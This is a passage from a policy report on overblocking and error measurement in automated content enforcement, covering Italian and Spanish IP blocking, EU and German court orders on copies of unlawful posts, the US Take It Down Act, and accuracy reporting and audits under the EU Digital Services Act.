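In a related ruling in December 2025, an administrative court ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. With those records, an outsider could finally measure the platform's accuracy by testing a sample of tickets against the evidence. By March 2026, according to Nemeroff and Terrell, AGCOM had offered only a supervised inspection of some of the records at its premises in Naples.

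Cloudflare lost its main case in summer 2026. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports that the regional administrative court of Lazio rejected all of Cloudflare's challenges and upheld the fine. Cloudflare had argued, among other things, that AGCOM issued its order without checking whether the rightsholders' reports were reliable. *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema* (Cundò, 2026) reports that Serie B, Italy's second-tier football league, welcomed the judgment. Cloudflare said it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

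The European Commission has been more cautious than either side suggests. In June 2025, after a complaint from Cloudflare and a trade association, it sent Italy comments on the planned extension. Techdirt's *As Site Blocking Is Increasing, European Commission Subtly Slaps Down Italy’s Piracy* (2025) quotes the Commission reminding Italy that the EU's Digital Services Act does not itself provide a legal basis for blocking orders and that Italy must respect freedom of expression. Cloudflare described the letter as criticizing a lack of oversight, but the quoted passages are milder. AGCOM adopted the extension in July.

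### Spain's match-day blocks

Spain, which has no equivalent of Piracy Shield, relies on an order that the football league LaLiga and a Telefónica subsidiary obtained from a Barcelona commercial court in December 2024. The order requires internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches, according to Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. LaLiga can add addresses without going back to the judge, as TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown* explains.

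The time limit on Spanish blocks should protect whoever next uses a blocked IP address far better than the Italian rules do. It doesn't protect lawful sites that share an address with a pirate site during the match, and LaLiga's lists regularly include Cloudflare addresses, which many sites share.

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI, 2026), a non-profit organisation, measured the effect of the blocks by comparing connections from Spanish networks with connections from a control point in Frankfurt between January and June 2026. Of 9.2 million popular domains, at least 554,510, or about 6%, were unreachable at some point during LaLiga broadcasts, including those of Amnesty International and Greenpeace. During most broadcasts, blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected over 400,000 domains, an average of at least 20,000 per address. About 90% of all affected domains used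 Cloudflare, according to Coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*.

Cloudflare paid for part of this research, though OONI says it worked independently. LaLiga has questioned the method. OONI's total may include some pirate sites, and a domain counts even if it was unreachable on only one network for one match. However, OONI tested actual connections from inside Spain, which the Twente researchers could not do in Italy.

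The News Media Coalition's *Spain’s Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy* reports that OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses. That is fewer than the Italian list contained, yet the number of affected domains was nearly 80 times the Twente figure of 7,114. The two studies used different data, but the most likely reason for the gap is that LaLiga targets addresses at Cloudflare, while AGCOM tells rightsholders to avoid content delivery networks. If so, the number of affected domains depends far more on which addresses are blocked than on how many.

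Until recently, France's media regulator verified each reported site before providers blocked it, and every block had an end date. Sommese and colleagues note that there were few complaints and think the end dates are probably why. Spain's experience suggests that end dates alone are not enough and that the prior check may have mattered more. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking.

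Spaniards whose sites are blocked have nobody obvious to turn to. LaLiga told one site owner, Carles Enric, to contact Cloudflare. He then contacted Vodafone, which replied that it was complying with the court's ruling and that there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage (Insider Sport, 2026). *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (Bustos, 2026) reported in September that the government and the judiciary both declined responsibility for third parties. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, also by Bustos, reported that a consultant in the province of Alicante had lost access to his business for a total of 115 hours by October. In November the blocks also made the support forum of Movistar, a Spanish internet provider, unreachable.

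LaLiga maintains that its blocks have judicial backing and are not indiscriminate. The judicial backing has held up so far. In March 2025 the Barcelona court rejected requests from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, to annul its order. That October a committee of Spain's Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end address blocking.

On 27 November 2026 Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because the appeal lacked "special constitutional significance". ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's appeal failed in the same way. The court did not consider whether the blocks are lawful or proportionate. RootedCON says it has no further legal routes within its reach, though the challengers may still be able to apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

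## Orders to find and remove copies of unlawful posts and intimate images

Italian and Spanish providers block an address before any official has looked at its content. By contrast, a court has usually read a defamatory post and ruled on it, and the difficulty is dealing with its copies.

To remove one post, a platform needs its web address so that an employee can open the page and delete the post. The platform can keep copies off its service only by comparing everything users upload with the original for as long as the order lasts. On a large social network only software can do that, so a judge who orders it is in practice ordering the platform to run a filter.

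| Kind of copy | Software that can find it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The same image file | Exact hash | Misses the image once somebody has resized it |
| The same image, cropped or with a new caption | Perceptual hash | Flags a post that shows the image to refute it |
| The same claim in other words | Classifier or language model | Confuses a report of the claim with the claim |

### What the Court of Justice allowed in 2019

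The leading European ruling began with a Facebook comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens in Austria's parliament. In April 2016 a user shared a news article that showed her photograph and added a comment calling her a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party", as translated by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2019). Facebook did not delete the comment when she asked. In December a Vienna court ordered the company to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the same assertions or others with an equivalent meaning. Facebook then blocked the original post, but only in Austria.

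An appeal court narrowed the order. Facebook still had to block identical statements, but had to block equivalent ones only after being told about them. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how far such an order could go, because the e-Commerce Directive forbids member states from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban does not cover monitoring "in a specific case", and that a post which a court has examined and found illegal is such a case. National courts may therefore order a host to remove identical content, whoever posted it. They may also include equivalent content, because otherwise people could evade the order by changing a few words and the victim would have to sue again each time. For equivalent content the Court set three conditions:

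- The message must remain essentially unchanged.
- The order must name the elements to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the infringement.
- Differences in wording must not force the host to make an "independent assessment" of the content.

The Court considered this burden acceptable because the host could use "automated search tools and technologies". It did not discuss how accurate those tools were, and its conditions do not require anyone to measure their accuracy. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, objected that the Court had ignored the limits of filters and the context of posts.

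The Court also allowed orders with worldwide effect, within the limits of international law. An insult that is unlawful in Austria may be lawful elsewhere, so removing a match that is correct under Austrian law can be overblocking in another country.

### When the copy is in a news report

If an Austrian newspaper posted a report on the lawsuit to Facebook, with Glawischnig-Piesczek's photograph and the three insults, a literal reading of the Vienna order would cover the post. But the post's message would be that a politician has sued over an insult, and the Court of Justice said that illegality comes from the message rather than from a particular combination of words.

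Facebook could delete every match, including the newspaper's post, or have someone read the matches and decide which are reports. The second option looks very much like the independent assessment the Court ruled out. A host can meet the condition fairly easily for plain reposts, but for quotations it can do so only by deleting lawful posts as well.

The better reading of the judgment is probably that the newspaper's post is neither identical nor equivalent, because the whole post must be compared and the report around the insults changes the post's meaning. But software that compares images or phrases does not compare whole posts, so the host would need a different tool or a human reader.

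The independent assessment condition is also no help to a newspaper whose post is removed, because the Court introduced it to spare hosts an excessive burden. In 2022, when it ruled on copyright filters, the Court first stressed that lawful uploads must actually stay available.

Language models can now often distinguish a report of an insult from the insult, which a word-matching search cannot do. A host that uses such a model is still assessing each post, though by machine, and the 2019 judgment does not settle whether a court may require this automated assessment. Someone would also have to test the model on posts that quote unlawful statements to report or criticise them.

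### The Künast meme and later European rulings

This problem has arisen in Germany, where Facebook users have for years shared a meme with a photograph of Renate Künast, a Green politician, and the words "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish". Künast never said this. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, traces the false quotation to a 2010 television discussion in which she told the author Thilo Sarrazin that integration starts with remembering the name of another guest, which he had just got wrong.

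Künast published a correction on Facebook in 2015, and the newsroom CORRECTIV has since published fact-checks explaining that she did not say the words the meme attributes to her. A filter that looked for her name near the false quotation could remove the correction and the fact-checks along with the meme.

According to the Frankfurt Regional Court's judgment, LG Frankfurt (2022), Meta replied to Künast's complaint about the meme that it could not see that the post was unlawful. Another version of the meme underlined a word in red and added a sentence about never forgetting who Germany's enemy is. The court ordered Meta to search for such variants itself. Basic Tutorials, a technology site, quotes the court's examples of variants, which include changed layouts, typing errors and pixel changes invisible to the eye.

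According to HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports Künast's lawsuit, Meta had argued that it lacked the technical means. The court answered that Meta had not shown the task to be unreasonable, even if a person had to assess altered text.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 judgment unless the employee only compares the copy with the original and does not reconsider whether it is unlawful. The employee can keep those tasks separate when the copy is a meme with a typing error, but not when a fact-check reproduces the meme, because the employee then has to understand the post to know whether its message is the same.

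The case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which paused it in February 2025 to wait for a ruling in *Russmedia*, a Romanian case. *Russmedia* concerned the use of someone's image without consent (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, its questions included whether hosts must check content before publication and take measures against copying.

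The Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that an online marketplace can share legal responsibility for the personal data in a user's advert. Korpisaari (2026) adds in *The CJEU’s Russmedia Judgment* that the e-Commerce Directive's liability exemptions cannot limit the marketplace's duties under data protection law. *Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) points out that the company could therefore be liable even though it had met its duty to remove material when notified. *A General Obligation to Monitor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the ruling reverses European platform liability rules. If so, hosts may have to search for unlawful personal data that no court has examined, and their filters would have no original already ruled unlawful to compare it with.

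*Russmedia* did not settle the Künast case, and on 27 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice referred its own questions to the European Court of Justice (Brenneke, 2026, *Löschung von Falschzitaten*). Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, said that a European ruling would carry more weight than a German one because courts in other countries would follow it.

German courts have applied similar duties to fake profiles. An appeal ruling in a Munich case (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) allows an order to cover future fake accounts that are identical or essentially the same, without a new complaint from the victim. An account matcher would compare names and photographs, so the most likely false positives are parody accounts and people who share the victim's name.

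### India's auto-block orders

India's Supreme Court went further, with orders that did not start from a post a court had already judged. Indian law bans advertising for tests that reveal the sex of a fetus, because some parents use them to abort girls. In *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*, filed in 2008, the petitioner alleged that search engines were breaking this ban.

In July 2016 the judges asked for a memorandum on how to stop search engines from carrying anything "that violates any legislation", according to SCC Online, a legal news service. This request went far beyond adverts for sex selection, so there was a risk of scope creep before anyone had built a filter. The judges also told the companies to attend a meeting with the government's technical experts.

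That September the Court told Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to "auto-block" prohibited adverts, so that nobody searching for them would see them. In November it told the government to set up an agency to take complaints from the public. The companies had 36 hours to delete what the agency reported and had to confirm that they had done so. In February 2017 the Court added that each company should have its own expert body to look for prohibited material. The record of proceedings in the Supreme Court of India's *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India* (2017) shows that the case was still before the judges that April.

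The agency and the expert bodies were both looking for adverts that the filter had missed, so their work would not uncover a medical article or news report that it had wrongly hidden. A keyword filter is likely to make such mistakes, because a student researching the ban and a couple looking for a clinic may well type the same words. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017) objected that the orders were undermining free expression online.

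### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, Congress requires the removal of copies of intimate images under the Take It Down Act, without any court ruling on the original. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the law to an October 2023 incident in which pupils used AI tools to turn photographs from two high school students' social media profiles into fake explicit images.

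The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images, including realistic AI forgeries, without the consent of the person shown. A separate part requires platforms to remove such images on request. This requirement covers websites and apps that mainly host users' posts, and sites that regularly publish such images, but not email or internet access providers.

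A request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

The Act does not define "known" or "identical". On a narrow reading, the platform has to remove only copies of the same file that it already knows about, and an exact hash would be enough to find them. A cropped version would then stay up until the victim sent another request. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, has suggested that businesses use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing. A platform that follows this advice will screen new uploads,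 which the Act does not expressly require.

The removal duty covers more images than the criminal offence does. For images of adults, the offence excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The removal section does not repeat these exclusions. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a topless protest and one of the protesters asks a platform to remove it. Publishing the photograph would probably not be a crime, but the platform could still have to remove it within 48 hours. The Congressional Research Service notes that speech on matters of public concern generally has stronger constitutional protection than speech on private matters.

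The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith from claims over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, provided the circumstances made its publication appear unlawful. The Act doesn't similarly protect a platform that refuses a request in good faith. Such a platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

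If a platform believes that a request is 99% likely to be false, refusing it still carries an expected penalty of up to $531 (1% of the $53,088 maximum), while granting it means removing one post. The risk is lower in practice, because the FTC has to show that the platform failed to comply "reasonably" and might not seek the maximum. Still, few companies would spend much on investigating a doubtful request when they could grant it.

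The Act gives users no way to appeal the removal of their posts, whereas a YouTube user who faces a copyright removal can file a counter-notice. Platforms do not have to notify users of removals, restore lawful images, or publish how many they removed by mistake. The Act sets no specific penalty for false requests.

### The first months of enforcement

On 11 May 2026, eight days before the removal duty took effect, the FTC wrote to remind large platforms of it. The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Just after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. It told them to comply immediately or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). By October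 the agency was planning an event to explain the law to librarians, according to the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

The agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no procedure for making them (FTC, 2026). These complaints will help investigators find images that platforms failed to remove. They are a poor source on wrongful removals because the site is not set up for people whose lawful posts were taken down.

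Platforms could collect the missing data with little extra work. The FTC already suggests giving each request a tracking number and keeping victims informed of its progress. If a platform also recorded the reason for each decision and had people review a random sample of the removals, it could estimate how many were wrong. To measure the hash matcher separately, it would have to record whether a person reported each image or the software found it.

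### Speed for victims and a way to correct mistakes

Victims have good reasons to want platforms to be required to remove posts quickly and find copies. By the time Künast sued in April 2021, the false quotation had been circulating for at least six years, and it kept returning after repeated reports. At the hearing in October 2026, she said a private person cannot hire 30 people to search the world for similar posts. Meta is much better placed to search its own service than a victim is.

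The case for fast removal is even stronger for intimate images, because other people can copy an image within minutes and deleting the original post later does not remove those copies. A platform can restore a lawful photograph removed by mistake after a few days, usually with much less harm to the person who posted it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted". Even Miers, who calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", accepts that such images do serious harm.

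This is a good argument for removing first and checking afterwards, but not for skipping the check. Delay also has different consequences for a news photograph or a political post, which may be worthless by the time a platform restores it.

However, if an appeal procedure let an uploader restore an image merely by asserting that the victim had consented, an abusive former partner could use it to put the image back online. The platform might also reveal the victim's identity by passing the removal request on to the uploader. A safer procedure would keep the image offline while a trained reviewer considered the appeal, and would not give the uploader the victim's details. News organisations could have a faster route, since a reviewer can often recognise a news photograph without asking anyone about consent.

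## Error reporting and yearly audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation software's mistakes, whereas the Take It Down Act does not require them to count wrongful removals. The DSA does not itself impose general filtering, and its Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users post. Platforms filter because of other laws, court orders, the risk of liability or their own terms of service. The DSA makes them account for the software through transparency reports, a public database and yearly audits.

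Article 15 requires providers to report at least once a year on the content they moderated. If they used automated tools, they must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

A platform that removes or restricts a post must also send the user a statement of reasons. A copy without personal data goes into a publicly searchable database that the European Commission has run since September 2023, according to its *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

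Under Article 37, the largest services must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. In October 2023 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation with more detailed rules on how auditors should work and word their conclusions.

### Germany's earlier reports

Germany introduced compulsory reports before the EU did. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to delete manifestly unlawful posts, normally within 24 hours of a complaint, and to regularly publish figures on complaints and deletions. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) cites these reports as evidence that regulation can standardise what companies publish.

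The first reports showed that a standard figure can mislead. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported complaints about more than 200,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about 1,704. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special form that was hard to find, and not those made through its ordinary reporting button. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for the incomplete report.

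Facebook's total stood out because its competitors' totals were over 100 times higher. A misleading error rate is harder to notice, since an implausibly low rate looks like good performance.

### What the law leaves open about accuracy

The DSA does not define "accuracy", so a company could report plain accuracy, which says little when nearly all items are harmless. Wei and colleagues demonstrate this with a filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which human annotators had labelled about 100,000 as toxic. In round numbers, the results were:

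| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33,000 | 24,000 |
| Left online | 67,000 | 1,576,000 |

The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, and 42% of its removals were wrong. Software that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

A platform also has to choose the ground truth, which can be whether reviewers judge a post to be illegal or whether they judge it to break the platform's own rules. Judging posts against the platform's rules is easier because moderators already have guidelines for them, but it allows a platform to broaden its rules and count the extra removals as correct. The platform must then choose which items to test. Wei and colleagues suggest either everything visible on the service or everything users have reported. The reported items would have a much higher base rate of violations.

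Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring both precision and recall. Low precision means the platform removes lawful speech, which restricts freedom of expression. Low recall leaves people exposed to unlawful content such as hate speech, which affects their right to non-discrimination. Wei and colleagues advise against merging the two measures into one score, because a reader could not tell which kind of mistake the platform was making.

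Measuring precision takes fairly little reviewing, but companies could object that measuring recall takes too much, because violations are rare among the posts still online. Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling to reduce the work. The platform scores every post still online with a classifier and groups the posts by score. Reviewers judge a small sample from each group, then judge more from the groups where their first answers varied most. The platform weights each group's result by the group's size to estimate the total number of missed violations. A poor classifier means reviewers have to judge more posts, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide which of the sampled posts are violations.

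The method was tested on personal attacks in six Reddit forums. Moderation had caught an estimated 10% or so of the attacks in a politics forum and 84% in a legal advice forum. The true shares are probably lower, because the calculation treats every removed comment as a personal attack. With this method, reviewers would need to judge roughly 1,000 comments in the politics forum and 5,000 in the legal advice forum to estimate the share of attacks among the remaining comments to within about 20%, compared with about 1,400 and 7,600 under simple random sampling.

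A company with thousands of moderators can easily make 5,000 judgements. Repeating this in all 24 official EU languages could take 120,000 judgements for each type of violation, which is a heavier burden but still possible for the largest platforms.

### The first comparable figures

Until 2026, each company chose its own measure of error. In October 2024, TikTok gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.1% for automated moderation of videos and adverts, Euronews reported. In an older report, X gave the number of appeals and successful appeals as its "possible rate of error", without separating decisions made by software from those made by people.

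In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist in a content safety team, describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more innocent posts, but how many could not be worked out from the appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, but that total doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong either.

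The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates. The largest services first used them for July to December 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight social networks. The templates are a clear improvement because they include accuracy, precision and recall. But Davy notes that the regulation did not define these measures, and companies could still choose what to test.

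The three figures together give a clue to that choice. If a company measured all three on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation. The results for Facebook and Instagram are based on the assumption that their reported accuracy of 100% was rounded up from 99.5% or more.

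| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | At most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country | Impossible (145%) |
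| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country | About 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | By country | About 59% |

Violations are rare among ordinary posts, so the low shares of violations in the items tested for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content suggest that these companies estimated what their software had missed in roughly normal traffic. On X and Pinterest, about three-quarters of the tested items would have been violations. Most of those items were probably posts that software, users or moderators had already picked out, so high recall on them is very weak evidence that few violations went unnoticed.

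TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok gives the same figure for recall, so it seems to have calculated recall by dividing the violations that its software handled by all the violations that it found. If so, violations that both the software and the moderators missed do not lower the figure.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher. The company may have used different test sets or averaged its results in different ways. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced its February report on 1 April.

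YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' content is the strangest figure. It means the software caught about one violation in 670. Its accuracy is still 98.9%, but software that flagged nothing would have scored the same on those items. YouTube may count as caught only the few posts that software removed without human involvement, or it may have used an unusual denominator. YouTube also reported some figures as ranges, so the numbers in the table may be approximate.

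Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be a mistake. Facebook and YouTube rank lowest, but they may have come closest to measuring what regulators should want to know. A company that samples ordinary posts risks publishing a lower figure than it would get by testing its software only on known violations. Unless the Commission prescribes the test set, it gives companies a reason to test only on known violations.

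Precision is easier to compare because all the platforms presumably calculated it from flagged items, though they may have checked those items differently. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions. Those checks could have been anything from a blind review of a random sample to a count of unsuccessful appeals. Even high precision leaves many mistakes on services of this size. Facebook reported taking 171.8 million actions on its own initiative over the half-year for breaches of its terms. If its 96% precision held for all of them, about 6.9 million were wrong.

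### Languages and changes over time

An overall error rate can hide poor performance in small languages, because most of the tested posts may be in English or another large language. A breakdown by language is meant to reveal this, but Trujillo and colleagues found in their main analysis that only four of the eight companies' services provided one. That count is uncertain, because they write elsewhere in the study that LinkedIn reported by country.

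Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of posts, so it used countries as a substitute. This works tolerably for Hungary but badly for Belgium, and it can't separate Catalan or Arabic posts from Spanish ones in Spain. The public database doesn't solve this problem either. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that platforms are not required to record the language of the content they moderate.

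Some companies may also lack people who can establish the ground truth. In its older report, X listed 1,275 moderators, of whom one had Bulgarian as a primary working language and one had Italian, though a few others knew Italian as a secondary language. With so few reviewers, X could hardly have produced a reliable error rate for Bulgarian posts.

Changes in what companies count can look like drift. TikTok (2025) reported removing 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025. It reported about 112 million for the second half, but that total included comments for the first time. The largest services published another round of harmonised reports in August 2026. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also gives TikTok's EU moderation staff as 3,738, down from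 6,354 in October 2024. Fewer moderators could mean fewer checks on the software, though better software might also need fewer moderators.

### When the database and the reports disagree

The Commission aligned the categories in the templates with those in the database so that outsiders could check one against the other, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues did this with 630 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. They compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

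| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
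| YouTube, adverts | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

In principle the two columns should match. Meta's figures and those for YouTube's adverts are reasonably close, but YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions on users' content as it entered in the database. For actions that followed a notice from the public, Snapchat entered 1.76 million in the database but reported 2,961.

The gaps do not prove that any company hid removals. Trujillo and colleagues think separate teams may prepare the two sets of data and interpret the rules differently. They gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries but one of the highest for its report. Still, an outsider calculating the share of decisions a platform reversed has to choose between denominators that can differ more than a hundredfold.

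The records are also inconsistent about which decisions were automated. X marked almost all its decisions as made without automation but reported making them on the day the post appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labeled no decision in the database as fully automated. An earlier study by members of the same group found similar contradictions at all three services in 2025, so the new templates did not resolve them.

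Some data also arrived too late to reveal a sudden rise in errors. The Act requires submission "without undue delay", but X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period. Its median delay over the half-year was 31 days, and TikTok's was nearly 18 days.

Researchers could not calculate an error rate even from a complete database, because it contains the date, the stated reason and the type of restriction, but not the post itself. They can use it to find a sudden jump in removals or a missing category, but not to judge whether a particular removal was right.

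### What the auditors tested

Auditors have the access that outside researchers lack. Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). A second round followed in late 2025. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor must recommend specific measures when its opinion is not positive.

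KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second-round audits of 23 services. KPMG is itself one of the main DSA auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the system as useful, but its figures are the best overview available:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Negative a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1), transparency report | 43% | 30% | 22% | About 31% |
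| Article 42(2), extra details including accuracy by language | 43% | 33% | 14% | About 31% |

Auditors could not reach a conclusion in the remaining cases. KPMG found remarks about missing accuracy and error indicators among the conclusions that were "positive with comments". A service could therefore leave out these indicators, which the Act requires, and still get a broadly favourable result. Most of the negative conclusions on Article 15 concerned other defects, such as missing categories of restrictions. Some auditors also checked published numbers against the company's internal data and found that they did not match.

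The accounting firm BDO's audit of X shows that a fully positive conclusion can mean little. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. It quotes all of Article 15(1), including the clause on accuracy and error, and lists eleven test steps. BDO's staff asked X about the transparency report, looked at it on the public website and confirmed that it contained items such as the number of official orders, notices and complaints. One step concerned information about automated tools and moderators' training, but none concerned the accuracy indicators. BDO concluded that X had complied "in all material respects" and recommended no changes.

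BDO gave this conclusion with "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. The assurance applies to whether X met its legal obligation. It does not mean that BDO verified X's error rate, and BDO does not describe recalculating any error figure or having anyone review a sample of posts.

The outside audits of Facebook that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2012 had a similar weakness. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar report in *Making Audits Meaningful* that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred only to Facebook's public policies when it assessed how the company supervised app developers. They argue that auditors need access to the system and its data, because an audit can otherwise become just an item on a compliance checklist.

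The audited company also chooses many of the criteria. X was responsible for interpreting its obligations and developing benchmarks, as Google was in the audit of its app store. The Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". In BDO's audit, this means enforcement in accordance with X's own policies. A company that writes both its policies and the benchmark is unlikely to fail. However, auditors do need some benchmark where the law is vague, and publishing it at least lets critics object.

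Overall opinions are a poor guide to these problems. KPMG counted 19 services with a negative overall opinion, including X, although X had no negative conclusion on any obligation. BDO gave X the negative opinion because it could not assess ten provisions that the Commission was already investigating. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as closer to public relations than to accountability, and considers the audits one of the Act's most significant attempts to deal with figures that nobody could verify. Auditors can use internal data to verify the figures, but BDO's test steps suggest that they don't always do so.

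### What the companies did next

A company that receives recommendations has to publish an audit implementation report describing what it will change or why it won't. BDO made no recommendation on Article 15, so X did not have to respond about its error figures. On out-of-court disputes, where the conclusion was "positive with comments", X (2025) also wrote that no measures were needed because BDO had recommended none.

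X nevertheless published accuracy, precision and recall in its harmonised report a few months later, most likely because the new template listed all three. The template did not specify how to calculate them, but it seems to have achieved more here than the audit, which did not examine the old figures.

X's first audit, by FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on several subjects that the Commission was investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, while the other services kept their auditors, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). Google, for example, reappointed EY. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to avoid being the most critical one in the market, although the change does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor.

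The Commission can also act on its own findings. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations under the Act. KPMG lists three that had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine on X, partly for defects in its advertising archive.

Auditors could test the error figures without new powers by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts, then comparing the results with the published precision and recall. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, propose a complementary method in which auditors simulate users and observe how a platform's algorithms respond. To test a filter this way, an auditor could post material whose status is already known, as researchers did with music on YouTube. The test wouldn't rely on the company's data, but it would cover only the kinds of content the auditor thought to post.

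## Accuracy standards set before an order in the United Kingdom

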